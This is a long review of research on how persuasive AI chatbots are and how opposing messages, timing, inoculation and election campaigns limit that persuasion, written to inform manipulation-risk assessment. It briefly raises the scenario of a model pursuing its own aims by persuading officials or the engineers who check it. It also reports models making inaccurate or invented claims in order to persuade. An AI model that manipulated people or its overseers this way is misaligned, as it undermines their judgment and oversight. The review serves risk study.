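# Counter-persuasion and contested influence in assessments of AI manipulation risk

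## What one-sided persuasion tests measure, and what a contested field adds

Research on AI persuasion examines how much a conversation with an AI system changes people's beliefs, votes or actions. Most of it concerns large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Governments and AI developers use the results to judge manipulation risk, the danger that someone with a capable model, or a model pursuing aims of its own, could steer public opinion or an official's decisions. Experiments show fairly clearly that when a chatbot argues for a position and nobody argues back, people move towards that position by several points on a hundred-point scale, and sometimes by more than ten.

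Outside an experiment, someone usually argues back. Parties campaign against each other, journalists check claims, and many people have voted the same way for twenty years. Such opposition can shrink a persuader's effect, cancel it or leave it unchanged, and an estimate of manipulation risk depends heavily on which happens.

### How a one-sided test works

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025, recruiting them through Prolific, a paid online study platform. Each participant read a few statements expressing one opinion on a political issue, rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and wrote down their reasons. Participants were then randomly assigned to a group. Those in the treatment group had a typed conversation with a language model instructed to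 persuade them of a particular stance. They had to complete at least two exchanges and could continue for up to ten; on average they completed seven, over about nine minutes. Afterwards they rated the same statements again. A control group gave its ratings without a persuasive conversation.

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers at the end, usually in percentage points. If the control group finishes at 50 and the treatment group at 60, the effect is ten points. Researchers need the control group because answers drift anyway, as people reconsider an issue or use the scale differently the second time. Random assignment addresses most other concerns, since it spreads age, party and temperament evenly across the groups. Because the effect is an average, a ten-point result may mean that everyone moved ten points, or that one person in ten crossed the whole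 scale while the rest did not move.

An experiment of this kind is a one-sided test because participants see only one side's case. The three experiments covered 19 models and 707 political stances. They involved 42,357 individuals, some of whom took part more than once, which brings the total participant count to 76,977.

### How large the effects are

Across all conditions in those experiments, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a statistical model to identify the conversations expected to be most persuasive, given the choice of language model, instructions and training. Those conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. Model size mattered less than many had feared. From a fitted curve, the researchers estimated that ten times more computing power added 1.6 points, whereas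 two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, of about equal size but with different post-training (the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from bulk text), differed by 3.5 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

Campaign advertising offers one comparison for such numbers. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 participants and two American policy questions. They measured the share of people who took the desired side afterwards, so their figures are not directly comparable with averages on a 0–100 scale. Compared with a placebo video, conversations with the models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a 30-to-60-second video of a human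 advocate raised it by 13.5. The models raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points, against 5.9 for an advertisement. This second comparison is weaker because a survey fault left the advertisement blank, so the researchers used an estimate from an earlier experiment, reweighted to resemble the new sample.

Anthropic's Claude models persuaded most and xAI's Grok least. Earlier work in a similar setting, with an older model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so the gap seems to have opened recently. But a seven-turn conversation takes far more attention than a one-minute video, and the researchers paid participants in both cases. The benchmark shows which of the two is more persuasive once people are taking part, while a campaign also has to get them to take part.

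Advertisements may be a weak comparison for AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not learn whether their partner was a human or a machine. Three of the experiments covered ten British policy questions, and the control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for a second attempt, after two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

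| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers held it to a human pace by limiting its messages to about 50 words and making it wait a minute and a half before each one. Without those limits, it averaged 294 words per message and answered in under a second. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the same charity raised it by just under 7 pence.

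In the United States, at least, votes in a real election were harder to move than opinions on policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants then reported how they would vote if the election were held that day. In the United States, the share who would vote for Kamala Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who talked with the pro-Harris model than among those who talked with the pro-Trump model, and the share for Donald Trump was 2.2 points lower. The corresponding gaps were 8 to 10 points in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland.

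These gaps are not directly comparable to the effects above, because the comparison group had talked to a model arguing for the other candidate. Each gap is the sum of both models' effects. Compared with participants' own answers before the conversation, the American shifts fall to 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to ordinary politics.

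### Facts, false claims and fading

The models in the British experiments were persuasive mostly because of how much information they gave. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and listening before arguing. The instruction to supply facts and evidence was the most effective, at 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for simply being told to be persuasive. The researchers then had one model extract every checkable claim from the conversations, 466,769 in all, and had another search the web and rate each claim's accuracy. Professional fact-checkers rated a sample of the claims and largely agreed with the model's ratings (a correlation of 0.84).

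About four claims in five were accurate, but the settings that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 78% of its claims right under other instructions and 62% when told to supply information. In the most persuasive combinations of settings, the models made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average.

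The evidence suggests that lies were not what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent supporting facts, it said more false things but persuaded no better. David Rand, who worked on both the British and the election experiments, made the same point to Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*: "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." The false claims seem more like a by-product of saying a great deal very quickly. Consistent with this, the 2026 experiments found that the number of claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that their partner had made things up was also almost uncorrelated with whether it had (a correlation of 0.05).

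The link between facts and persuasion does not always hold, though. Chen and colleagues gave the same information instruction to newer models. It made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive, but it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 points to 11.0. In these conversations, citing sources and numbers was not detectably associated with a larger change of mind, while urging the listener to take concrete action was strongly associated with one. These associations are exploratory because the tactics were not randomly assigned, but they are a reason not to treat "more facts, more persuasion, less accuracy" as a fixed property of AI.

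One-sided tests favor false claims because no one in the conversation has a reason to point them out. An opponent who checked the claims would find more false ones to attack from the models pushed hardest to persuade.

Immediate measurements also don't show how long the shifts last. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. A summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* puts the figure for the election experiments at roughly a third after more than a month. Much less remained in the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people from their contest with human experts, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points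 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The effect on gifts to charity was not detectable after four and a half months.

The experiments cannot show how much of this fading is forgetting and how much is counter-persuasion. In the intervening months, participants read news, talked to friends and heard from politicians, and some of what they heard presumably contradicted the chatbot.

### Where opposition comes from

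The 2026 study opens by discussing contests in which rival parties compete for the same audience, but its experiments do not include one. The world champion debater and the AI each spoke to listeners without an opponent, so the AI's lead is a difference between two one-sided tests. In the election experiments, each voter also talked with either the pro-Carney model or the pro-Poilievre model, never both. The results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about which persuader is stronger alone, but almost none about how much influence remains when two of them try to persuade the same person.

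Outside the tests, at least four kinds of opposition could hinder a persuader. Rival campaigns make the opposite case to the same voters. Journalists and institutions can expose a persuader, correct its claims, or shut its accounts. A defender model, an AI system that warns, advises or answers on behalf of the person being persuaded, might one day be present in every such conversation. Targets may also resist because of what they already know and the groups they belong to.

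Unlike the other sources of resistance, the target's own resistance is already included in the measurements, because participants bring their knowledge and loyalties to the experiment. This resistance can be considerable. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports on an experiment in which ChatGPT argued against economic misconceptions over three rounds and persuaded less when people saw it as politically biased. But in the 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking with the AI. Disagreement with a policy is evidently not much of a barrier to persuasion, though attachment to a party or a candidate may be a stronger one.

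Rivals, journalists and defender models do not take part in the conversation. Participants still encountered competing influences outside it, and the American voters were in the middle of an intense campaign, but that campaign reached both groups alike and did not respond to the chatbot. An experiment of this kind therefore measures the effect of one additional conversation while everyone else carries on as before. It cannot show what happens when a rival sees the persuader gaining ground and responds.

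Suppose a town is about to vote on building a swimming pool, and a supporter goes from door to door. If no one rebuts, exposes or competes with her, she is working in an uncontested field. The field becomes contested when rivals, defenders or institutions reach the same people, for example when a residents' group sends its own volunteers down the same streets or the local paper looks into her figures for the running costs.

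Her visits can then have no net effect for two different reasons. One is offset, in which both sides' messages have an effect but the effects roughly cancel. For example, her visits may win over six households in a hundred while the other side's visits win six back. The other is saturation, which may happen in the last week of the campaign, when everybody has heard about the costs and the children's swimming lessons so often that one more visit from either side does nothing.

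Offset and saturation may produce the same vote count, but the risk is different. Under offset, her persuasion still works, and the vote will move in her direction if the residents' group runs out of volunteers. Under saturation, she would gain little even if the group stopped campaigning. Field experiments in elections, where the average effect of campaign contact is often close to zero, are relevant to which of the two is happening. The American election experiment found smaller shifts than those in Canada and Poland, which would fit saturation, since few American voters can have been unfamiliar with the arguments about Trump. That is a guess, however, because the experiments also gave the models different instructions, and party loyalty might explain the gap just as well.

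### A simple formula for the net shift

The simplest way to put opposition into the arithmetic is to subtract it. For a persuader A and an opponent B who pulls the other way:

net shift = (effect A × share reached by A − effect B × share reached by B) × share of the shift that lasts

Each effect is the persuasive effect from a one-sided test. The share reached is the fraction of the population that takes in that side's message, which for a chatbot means people who hold a real conversation with it. The last term accounts for fading. Suppose an AI arguing for A has an effect of 10 points and reaches 40% of a population, and a third of the shift lasts. With no opponent, average opinion ends up 1.3 points towards A. An opponent of equal strength and reach would reduce that to zero. If A reaches only one person in a hundred, the result is 0.03 points, and whether anyone opposes it hardly matters.

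A 10-point laboratory effect could therefore correspond to a shift large enough to decide a close vote or one too small for any poll to detect. Most of the difference comes from quantities that the persuasion experiments do not measure, of which reach may well be the most important. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure varies far more between people than persuasive power varies between messages, and that it is hard to get people to type attentively for fifteen minutes without paying them.

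The formula's boldest assumption is that hearing both sides changes a person's view by A's separate effect minus B's. People might instead discount both, side with whoever spoke last, or return to the party they started with. Experiments that show the same person both sides can test this directly. The formula also treats B's activity as fixed, although a real opponent may spend more when A does well. It may also count opposition twice. If people who disagreed with the chatbot caused part of the fading over ten months, the last term already includes some of B's effect.

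An average can also hide movement. Two persuaders whose effects cancel out on average may have pushed half the population one way and half the other, leaving it more divided. In some of the cases that worry people most, the population is a single person, such as an official deciding whether to grant a licence or an engineer who checks the AI itself. A persuader then either reaches that person or doesn't, and the opposition is whoever else talks to them before the decision.

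## What happens when one person hears both sides

Political scientists have tested the subtraction in that formula, mostly by studying framing, which means describing an issue so that one consideration stands out. A newspaper can present an extremist group's planned march as a question of free speech or public safety, and readers of the two versions tend to form different opinions of the event. For years nearly all framing experiments showed each person only one version. In the early 2000s researchers began showing the same person both, and the results only partly support subtraction.

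### How a message changes an opinion

*Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) starts from a three-step account of how a consideration comes to affect an opinion. The consideration must be available, meaning the person already knows of it and understands it. A warning about municipal debt has no effect on someone who doesn't know what municipal debt is. The consideration must also be accessible, meaning it comes to mind at the moment of judging. Finally, the person must find it applicable, meaning relevant to the question and weighty enough to count.

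Mentioning a consideration can bring it to mind with hardly any thought on the listener's part, but judging whether it applies takes effort. People make that effort when they care about the issue, and also when someone contradicts what they have just heard, because opposing claims invite comparison. Someone who hears only about free speech may never ask how much it matters in this case, but she more or less has to once she also hears about the risk of a riot.

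The framing literature often writes an attitude as a weighted sum:

attitude = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …

Each v is how good or bad the proposal looks on one consideration, each w is the weight the person gives that consideration, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a resident thinks the swimming pool from the earlier example would be good for children's health (+3) and bad for the town's finances (−3). If she weights the two equally, her attitude is 0. A supporter who talks only about health might raise that weight to 0.7, which makes her attitude 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2. An opponent who then talks about money can push the weights back to 0.5 each, which returns her attitude to 0 even though her beliefs about the pool have stayed the same throughout.

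A chatbot that supplies dozens of facts probably does more than shift the weights. It can change the v's, by persuading her that the pool would cost less than she thought, and it can add considerations that are new to her. An opponent who only reminds her of the budget counters the shift in weights but doesn't change the new beliefs. Framing experiments are therefore better evidence about competing emphases than about competing facts, and the persuasive models in the British experiments relied mostly on facts.

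### The 2007 experiments

Chong and Druckman ran two experiments with adults and college students. In one, 869 participants gave their opinion of a proposal to manage urban growth by limiting development. In the other, 1,277 participants judged whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. The control group read no arguments. The other participants read arguments for one side or both, and these varied in strength and number.

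To choose strong and weak arguments, the researchers first asked a separate group how persuasive they found various arguments. On urban growth, the strong argument in favor was that the plan would preserve open space, and the strong argument against was that it would raise housing prices. The weak argument in favor was about a closer sense of community, and the weak argument against was that the plan asked voters to decide matters they might not understand. On the rally, the strong arguments were free speech and public safety.

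"Strong" in this design means only that other people rated the argument as persuasive. *Framing Theory*, a review from the same year by the same two political scientists, warns that a strong frame need not be sound and can rest on exaggeration or fear.

The table sets the main results against what simple subtraction would lead one to expect.

| What participants read | What subtraction predicts | What happened |
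|---|---|---|
| One strong argument | Opinion moves its way | Opinion moved its way |
| The same strong argument twice | About twice the movement | Little more movement than from reading it once |
| One weak argument | Little movement | Little or no movement |
| Strong arguments on both sides | No net movement | Opinion close to the control group's |
| A strong argument against a weak one | Slightly less movement than from the strong argument alone | The strong argument prevailed, and the weak one sometimes backfired |

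Subtracting one argument's effect from the other's predicts the result well in the case people usually have in mind, where two equally strong arguments meet. Each strong argument shifted opinion when read alone, but together they left average opinion about where it would have been with no argument at all. This is the clearest form of offset, since it happens within one reader in one sitting.

The number of messages mattered much less than their strength, and a side could not make up for a poor argument by repeating it. This counts against the idea that the effects of messages add up, which predicts that a side that spoke twice would beat a side that spoke once. Repetition probably adds little because the first reading already makes the consideration accessible, a form of saturation that happens in one person within a few minutes.

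Subtraction also fails when a strong argument meets a weak one, and here the stronger persuader does better than predicted. If the strong argument moves people 10 points alone and the weak one moves them 2 points the other way, subtraction predicts a net shift of 8. In some of the contests the weak argument helped the other side, which in this example would make the shift 10 or more. Readers who compare the two may conclude that the weaker side has nothing better to offer. This backfire is the least certain of the results, because it appeared only in some combinations and dividing the sample among so many conditions left each group fairly small. Even where it didn't backfire, the weak reply did almost nothing for its side.

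An opponent can speak to the same people for the same amount of time and still give them no protection. A risk assessment that treated this as contested influence would overrate the opposition. A reply counts as opposition only if it would persuade people who heard only that reply.

By that standard, most of the human persuaders in the 2026 experiments on AI and expert humans would count as strong opponents. A debate between an elite debater and the AI would be more like two strong arguments of unequal strength than a strong argument against a weak one. A plausible first guess for the net effect is the difference between their effects when each spoke alone, a 4.6-point lead for the AI. The 2007 experiments do not test this guess closely, because the researchers sorted arguments only into strong and weak.

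### Two ways to cancel

Even when two strong messages offset each other, the people who heard them may end up with quite different views. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Sniderman and Theriault (2004) asked Americans about government spending on the poor and about a rally by an extremist group. Some respondents heard only one frame, for instance that the spending would help poor people get ahead. Others heard only the opposing frame, that it would mean higher taxes. A third group heard both.

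People who heard one frame tended to follow it, including many whose own values favored the other side. Those who heard both tended to choose the side that matched their values. Sniderman and Theriault argued from this that one-sided framing experiments had made citizens look like puppets because they removed the competition that lets people work out where they stand.

Alternatively, a person who hears both sides may give some weight to each argument and settle on a lukewarm position between them, whatever her values.

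Average support can be the same whether hearing both sides divides people by their values or brings everyone to the middle. Suppose half of a town values low taxes, the other half values public services, and support for a proposed town pool averages 50 out of 100 before anyone campaigns. After hearing both sides, the two halves might move to 30 and 70, or everyone might end up at 50. To tell these outcomes apart, a researcher has to measure how closely answers follow people's values or how widely the answers spread.

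The difference matters for risk because views in the divided town are durable. People there have connected the issue to commitments that they held before the persuader arrived and will hold after she leaves. In the lukewarm town, nobody has settled on a view, and the next message may decide the matter.

When the two messages differ in strength, the middle position also gives a different number from subtraction. Suppose the control group averages 60, people who hear only the supporter average 70, and people who hear only the opponent average 40. Subtraction gives 60 + 10 − 20 = 50, the midpoint between the two messages is 55, and a full return to the starting point gives 60. With equally strong messages, all three rules give the same answer, so we cannot tell from the cancellation in the 2007 experiments which rule people follow.

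Sniderman and Theriault's optimism also depends on their choice of arguments. They paired strong, familiar frames, and competition works best in that kind of contest. The 2007 results suggest that when the arguments are unequal, debate does not reliably return people to their values.

In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) gave Americans strong and weak arguments about offshore oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill on the legal status of immigrants who arrived as children. Some participants also learned where the two parties stood. When participants had no reason to think the parties were far apart, the stronger argument had more influence. When they learned that the parties were sharply divided, they tended to side with their own party regardless of which side had the better argument, and they grew more confident in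 their views.

A persuader with better arguments has a real advantage on questions where political parties have not taken sides. The advantage shrinks where they have, and people are harder to persuade with good arguments as well as manipulative ones. Parties have not taken sides on many decisions that a manipulator might care about, such as a technical standard or a procurement rule.

### The average across many experiments

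Experiments that cover only a few issues can mislead, so it helps to compare them with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner combined more than a hundred political framing experiments. Framing had a medium-sized effect on attitudes overall, which by convention means a standardised difference (d) of about 0.5. When a competing frame was present, the estimated effect was d = 0.18.

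A d of 0.18 means that the average opinion among people who received the message is 0.18 standard deviations from the average in the comparison group. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, that is 5.4 points. The typical person who received the message would be at about the 57th percentile of the comparison group.

Competition therefore seems to remove more than half of a frame's effect, but not all of it. The remainder is better read as the average effect left when opponents' replies vary in quality, which is roughly what happens in public life. It does not show that opposing messages fail to offset each other, because the average combines evenly matched contests with lopsided ones, in which the stronger side keeps most of its gain.

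If the same proportion held for chatbots, the 9.4-point average in the British experiments would fall to three or four points once people had heard a competing case. That estimate is unreliable because a frame is usually a sentence or a paragraph, while the conversations lasted nine minutes. A short rebuttal might reduce the effect of a long conversation much less than one paragraph reduces the effect of another.

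Discussion among ordinary people can partly substitute for a rival message from a campaign or institution, as long as the persuader has not given all of them the same case. Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, had participants read one-sided material on campaign finance reform and then discuss it. The framing effect survived in groups whose members had all read the same version but disappeared in groups that mixed readers of different versions.

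### When the answer comes later

In most of these experiments, people read both sides within a few minutes, but in a campaign the reply may come a month after the claim. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) reports two experiments that compared messages that arrived together with messages that arrived days or weeks apart.

Opposing messages cancelled each other out when they arrived together, as before. When time passed between the same messages, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

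The fading in the AI experiments shows how large the advantage of speaking last could be. Suppose a chatbot shifts opinion by 10 points and 40% of that shift survives a month, roughly as with GPT-4o. If an equally strong opponent replies after that month, 4 points of the first shift remain and the reply moves opinion 10 points the other way, for a net shift of 6 points toward the opponent. If both had spoken on the same day, the net shift would have been zero. If the opponent had replied a month before a vote and the chatbot had spoken again just before it, the chatbot would be ahead.

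The exception was people who had weighed the first message carefully when they received it. In an experiment on the Patriot Act, the American anti-terrorism law of 2001, the researchers induced this by asking some participants to judge how far each statement raised or lowered their support for the law. Other participants judged a feature of the wording instead. Those who had formed an opinion as they read kept it, and gave the earlier message more weight than the later one. Those who had attended to the wording had not formed much of an opinion to keep, and followed the most recent message.

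In *Counter-Framing Effects* (2013), Chong and Druckman varied the timing and repetition of replies to an earlier message and found that the best strategy for the replying side depends on the audience. People who are motivated to form strong opinions tend to defend their first position against a reply, so an opponent has good reason to answer early. A late reply can still persuade people who form opinions loosely, but so can the next message from the other side.

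An older experiment shows that the timing of the decision matters, as well as the gap between messages. Miller and Campbell (1959) rearranged the transcript of a damages trial into one block for each side. They varied whether a week passed between the two blocks and between the second block and the verdict. The side that spoke last had the advantage when a week separated the blocks and participants judged immediately after the second. The side that spoke first had the advantage when the blocks came back to back and participants judged a week later. The usual explanation is that the second message has faded less in the first case, while in the second case both have faded about equally and the one heard first makes a stronger impression.

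Reading an argument twice in one session added little in the 2007 study, but hearing it again after several weeks restores an effect that has faded. The advantage of being heard last goes to whichever side can keep repeating its argument. A chatbot that people consult every day could do this easily, while a residents' group with a dozen volunteers could not.

Effortful processing during a conversation with an AI may make the resulting opinions more durable, but on this evidence it does not stop them from fading. The British participants had to type out their reasons and respond to objections, which looks more like careful weighing than skimming. Yet little of the AI's effect in the expert contest remained at the last follow-up.

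### Warning people beforehand

An opponent who expects a persuasion attempt can also speak first. In the early 1960s, the social psychologist William McGuire proposed that people can build resistance to persuasion much as they build resistance to a virus, through exposure to a weakened dose. In this approach, called inoculation, the defender warns people that someone will attack their belief, then shows them a mild version of the attack along with its refutation. The warning motivates them to defend the belief, and the refutation gives them some arguments and practice.

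McGuire and Papageorgis (1961) tested the idea on beliefs that people had rarely heard disputed, such as that they should brush their teeth after every meal. Participants whose beliefs were not attacked averaged 12.6 on a 15-point scale of agreement. An attack with no preparation lowered the average to 6.6. Participants who had first read arguments supporting the belief averaged 7.4 after the attack, and those who had first read objections and their refutations averaged 10.3. Reading the refutations prevented about three fifths of the drop, and reading the supporting arguments prevented about an eighth.

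Later estimates are more modest. Banas and Rains (2010) pooled decades of inoculation experiments and found an average effect of d = 0.43 compared with no preparation. Lu and colleagues (2023) pooled 42 studies of inoculation against misinformation, with about 42,500 participants, and found that inoculated people rated false items as less credible (d = −0.36) and true items as somewhat more credible (d = 0.20). Outside the laboratory, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube advertisements, and viewers' ability to recognise the techniques improved by about 5% on average.

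Most of the recent figures measure whether people can spot a misleading headline or name a technique, not whether their opinions hold when someone tries to change them. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on games that teach people to recognise fake news and concluded that players had mainly become more suspicious of all news, including true news. The larger meta-analysis suggests otherwise, so this objection may apply more to the games than to inoculation in general. Protection also wears off. Maertens and colleagues (2021) found that the effect of one such game lasted three months when the researchers tested people regularly, but faded within two months when they did not.

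The harder problem in defending people against a conversational AI is knowing what to refute. McGuire's refutations dealt with particular objections, whereas a chatbot adapts its argument to whatever the listener has just said. The usual remedy is to warn people about techniques, such as emotional manipulation or false dilemmas. But a lesson on emotional manipulation would not prepare anyone for a model that persuades by making many factual claims. A warning that many of those claims might be wrong would be more relevant, though it may not help listeners who are as poor at spotting made-up claims as those in the 2026 experiments.

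A persuader can also inoculate people against the other side's arguments. Lumsdaine and Janis (1953) played American high-school students a radio talk arguing that the Soviet Union would need at least five years to produce atomic bombs in large numbers. One version gave only the supporting case, and another also mentioned and answered objections. A week later, some of the students heard a talk for the opposite view. Of these students, 2% of those who had heard the one-sided version still held the first talk's position, compared with 61% of those who had heard the version with objections. The experiment is old and covered a single topic, but it suggests that whoever describes the other side's arguments first gains a considerable advantage. A chatbot in a seven-turn conversation does this almost automatically by answering the listener's doubts.

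### Better arguments, or more of them

A persuader with stronger arguments than its opponents keeps much of its advantage when people hear both sides. How well competition protects people depends on how strong the opposing case is, and a weak rebuttal may be slightly worse than none. An assessment of a capable model should therefore estimate the strength of the best opposing case that the same people will actually hear, for which the number of opponents is a poor measure.

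A persuader whose only advantage is having more messages gains little from repeating one argument in one sitting. It gains more from spacing its messages out, speaking shortly before the decision, and reaching people before anyone else does. Sending more messages may also help it find better ones. Participants in the 2007 study read the same argument twice, but a model can produce twenty different arguments and find out which works on a given listener. No framing experiment has tested this kind of repetition, and the finding that frequency matters little probably does not extend to it.

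The subtraction in the formula for the net shift works tolerably well when both cases are strong and arrive together. If the reply is weak, B's effect is close to zero. If the reply arrives weeks later, the fading term has to apply to each message separately, from the day people heard it to the day they decide. An assessor who knows that the decision date is fixed, as with an election or a licensing hearing, can at least work out which side is likely to have the last word.

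## What election campaigns show about rival persuasion

Elections have fixed dates, well-funded opponents and public results, so they are the obvious place to study competing persuasion outside a laboratory. Many people think rival campaigns offset each other, leaving the result about the same as if neither had campaigned. They often cite a well-known finding that campaigns hardly change anyone's vote, but that finding doesn't show that the campaigns offset each other. Better evidence comes from television, where one side sometimes runs many more advertisements than the other.

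### A best estimate of zero

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 earlier field experiments and added nine of their own. In these experiments, campaigns deliver their messages to voters during an actual election. Kalla and Broockman ran the nine new ones, most of them in 2016, with Working America, a canvassing organisation that backed Democratic candidates. Usually, canvassers made the case for a candidate to a randomly chosen group of voters and read a placebo script to the rest. Both groups later answered questions about the race in online surveys, which included dozens of other questions so that few people would connect the survey with the visit.

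The 40 earlier experiments suggest that contact within two months of a general election persuades about one voter in 800. With the new studies included, visits and phone calls moved the vote by an estimated 0.58 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66), and mail, advertisements and other impersonal contact moved it by 0.28 points (−0.27 to 0.83). "Zero" therefore means an effect too small to detect, and probably smaller than a point or two.

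### Why this zero is not two campaigns cancelling

Suppose the swimming-pool supporter visits 500 of the town's 1,000 households, chosen at random, while the residents' group sends leaflets to all 1,000. The leaflets affect both halves of the town in the same way. If her visits win over six households in a hundred, the visited half will end up six points more favorable than the other half, even if the leaflets win back as many votes across the town. To hide her effect, the residents' group would have to reply only to the households she visited, and it doesn't know which those are.

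Rival campaigns in the field experiments did not know which voters were in the treatment group. If both sides' contacts had been moving votes in opposite directions, the experiments would therefore have detected one side's effect. Kalla and Broockman conclude that contact close to a general election has, on average, no persuasive effect for an opponent to cancel.

Kalla and Broockman's experiments measure a marginal effect, meaning the effect of one more contact with everything else, including the opponents' activity, unchanged. A marginal effect of zero doesn't show what would happen if one party stopped campaigning while the other continued. Nor does it rule out, as they acknowledge, that many effects too small to detect add up over a whole campaign. They suggest that a party could test this by randomly choosing the districts in which it campaigns, or the strategy it uses in each.

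A zero effect could also arise because voters had received too many contacts. Kalla and Broockman doubt this explanation, because the great majority of voters in their canvassing studies had no other persuasive visit at the door. Contact also changed votes in primaries and ballot measures, where campaigns were competing hard.

Their own explanation is also saturation, but with information rather than contacts. By the last weeks of a general election, they argue, the news has exposed voters to nearly everything a canvasser could tell them, and voters have kept the parts they care about. The party label next to a candidate's name then settles the choice for most people. Like participants in the framing experiments who were given both sides, voters already have the opposing considerations in mind before the canvasser arrives, so one more mention of any of them changes little. If that is right,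 silence from one campaign in the final month would change hardly any votes.

### Early gains and missing party labels

Campaign contact did persuade voters when it came long before election day and researchers measured its effect immediately. The average effect was about 3 percentage points, excluding one exceptional study. In three cases, researchers could also check whether the gain lasted and whether the same kind of contact worked later in the campaign. The table shows the change in support in percentage points.

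| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

In the table, only the effects of early contact measured immediately afterward are statistically distinguishable from zero. Those early gains fade, much as they did in the chatbot experiments. Late contact produces no detectable gain even when measured soon afterward, so fading can't explain that result.

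The one-sided tests of AI on policy issues resemble early campaign contact whose effect is measured immediately. Participants answered right after the conversation, usually about an issue on which no campaign was trying to win their vote. The tests may therefore be a good guide to what an AI could do a year before a vote, but not to what it could do in the last month.

Contact also worked in races where voters couldn't use party labels to choose between candidates. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, visits from Working America raised support for its candidate by about 11 points a week later, nearly three times the average for primaries. In the last week of the campaign the estimated effect was still 9 points, but it was too uncertain to rule out zero. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers argued for the Democratic candidates for president and Senate with no detectable effect.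 At the end of the same visits, they left leaflets about a nonpartisan state Supreme Court race, and support for their candidate in that race rose by roughly 9 points. Some people may have been looking at the leaflet when they answered the survey, which would inflate the figure.

Nearly all the primaries and ballot measures in the analysis were competitive, so the mere presence of an active opponent does not remove a persuader's effect. Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference between types of election mostly to the party label. But voters also tend to know much less about primary candidates than about presidential nominees, and comparing types of election cannot separate the two explanations.

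Campaigns did occasionally persuade people close to a general election, after putting unusual effort into finding the right voters. In Oregon in 2008, an organisation that supported abortion rights surveyed voters to find those who agreed with it, then wrote to them about the incumbent Republican senator, whose record on abortion many of them had misunderstood. The letters raised support for his opponent by about 4 points. Kalla and Broockman think such cases are rare, because most voters don't answer surveys and so campaigns can't identify them individually. A chatbot might avoid this problem, since it learns what people think by talking to them. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little in the British experiments, but the Oregon campaign also chose which voters to approach.

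### When one side has more advertisements

Testing directly whether rival campaigns offset each other requires places where one advertises more than the other. Simply comparing places would mislead, because campaigns advertise most where they already expect to do well. American television offers a way around this. Stations serve groups of counties called media markets, and campaigns buy advertising for a whole market at a time, so voters in two similar rural counties in the same state can see very different numbers of advertisements if a market boundary runs between them. In 2008, for example, some Illinois voters saw more presidential advertising than others because they watched stations in St. Louis, which also serve Missouri, where the race was close.

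Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, used such boundaries to study more than 4,500 races from 2000 to 2018. For each county, they subtracted the number of Republican advertisements in the last two months from the number of Democratic ones. The table gives their results for counties along market boundaries. The last column is the change in a candidate's share of the two-party vote for every 100-advertisement lead.

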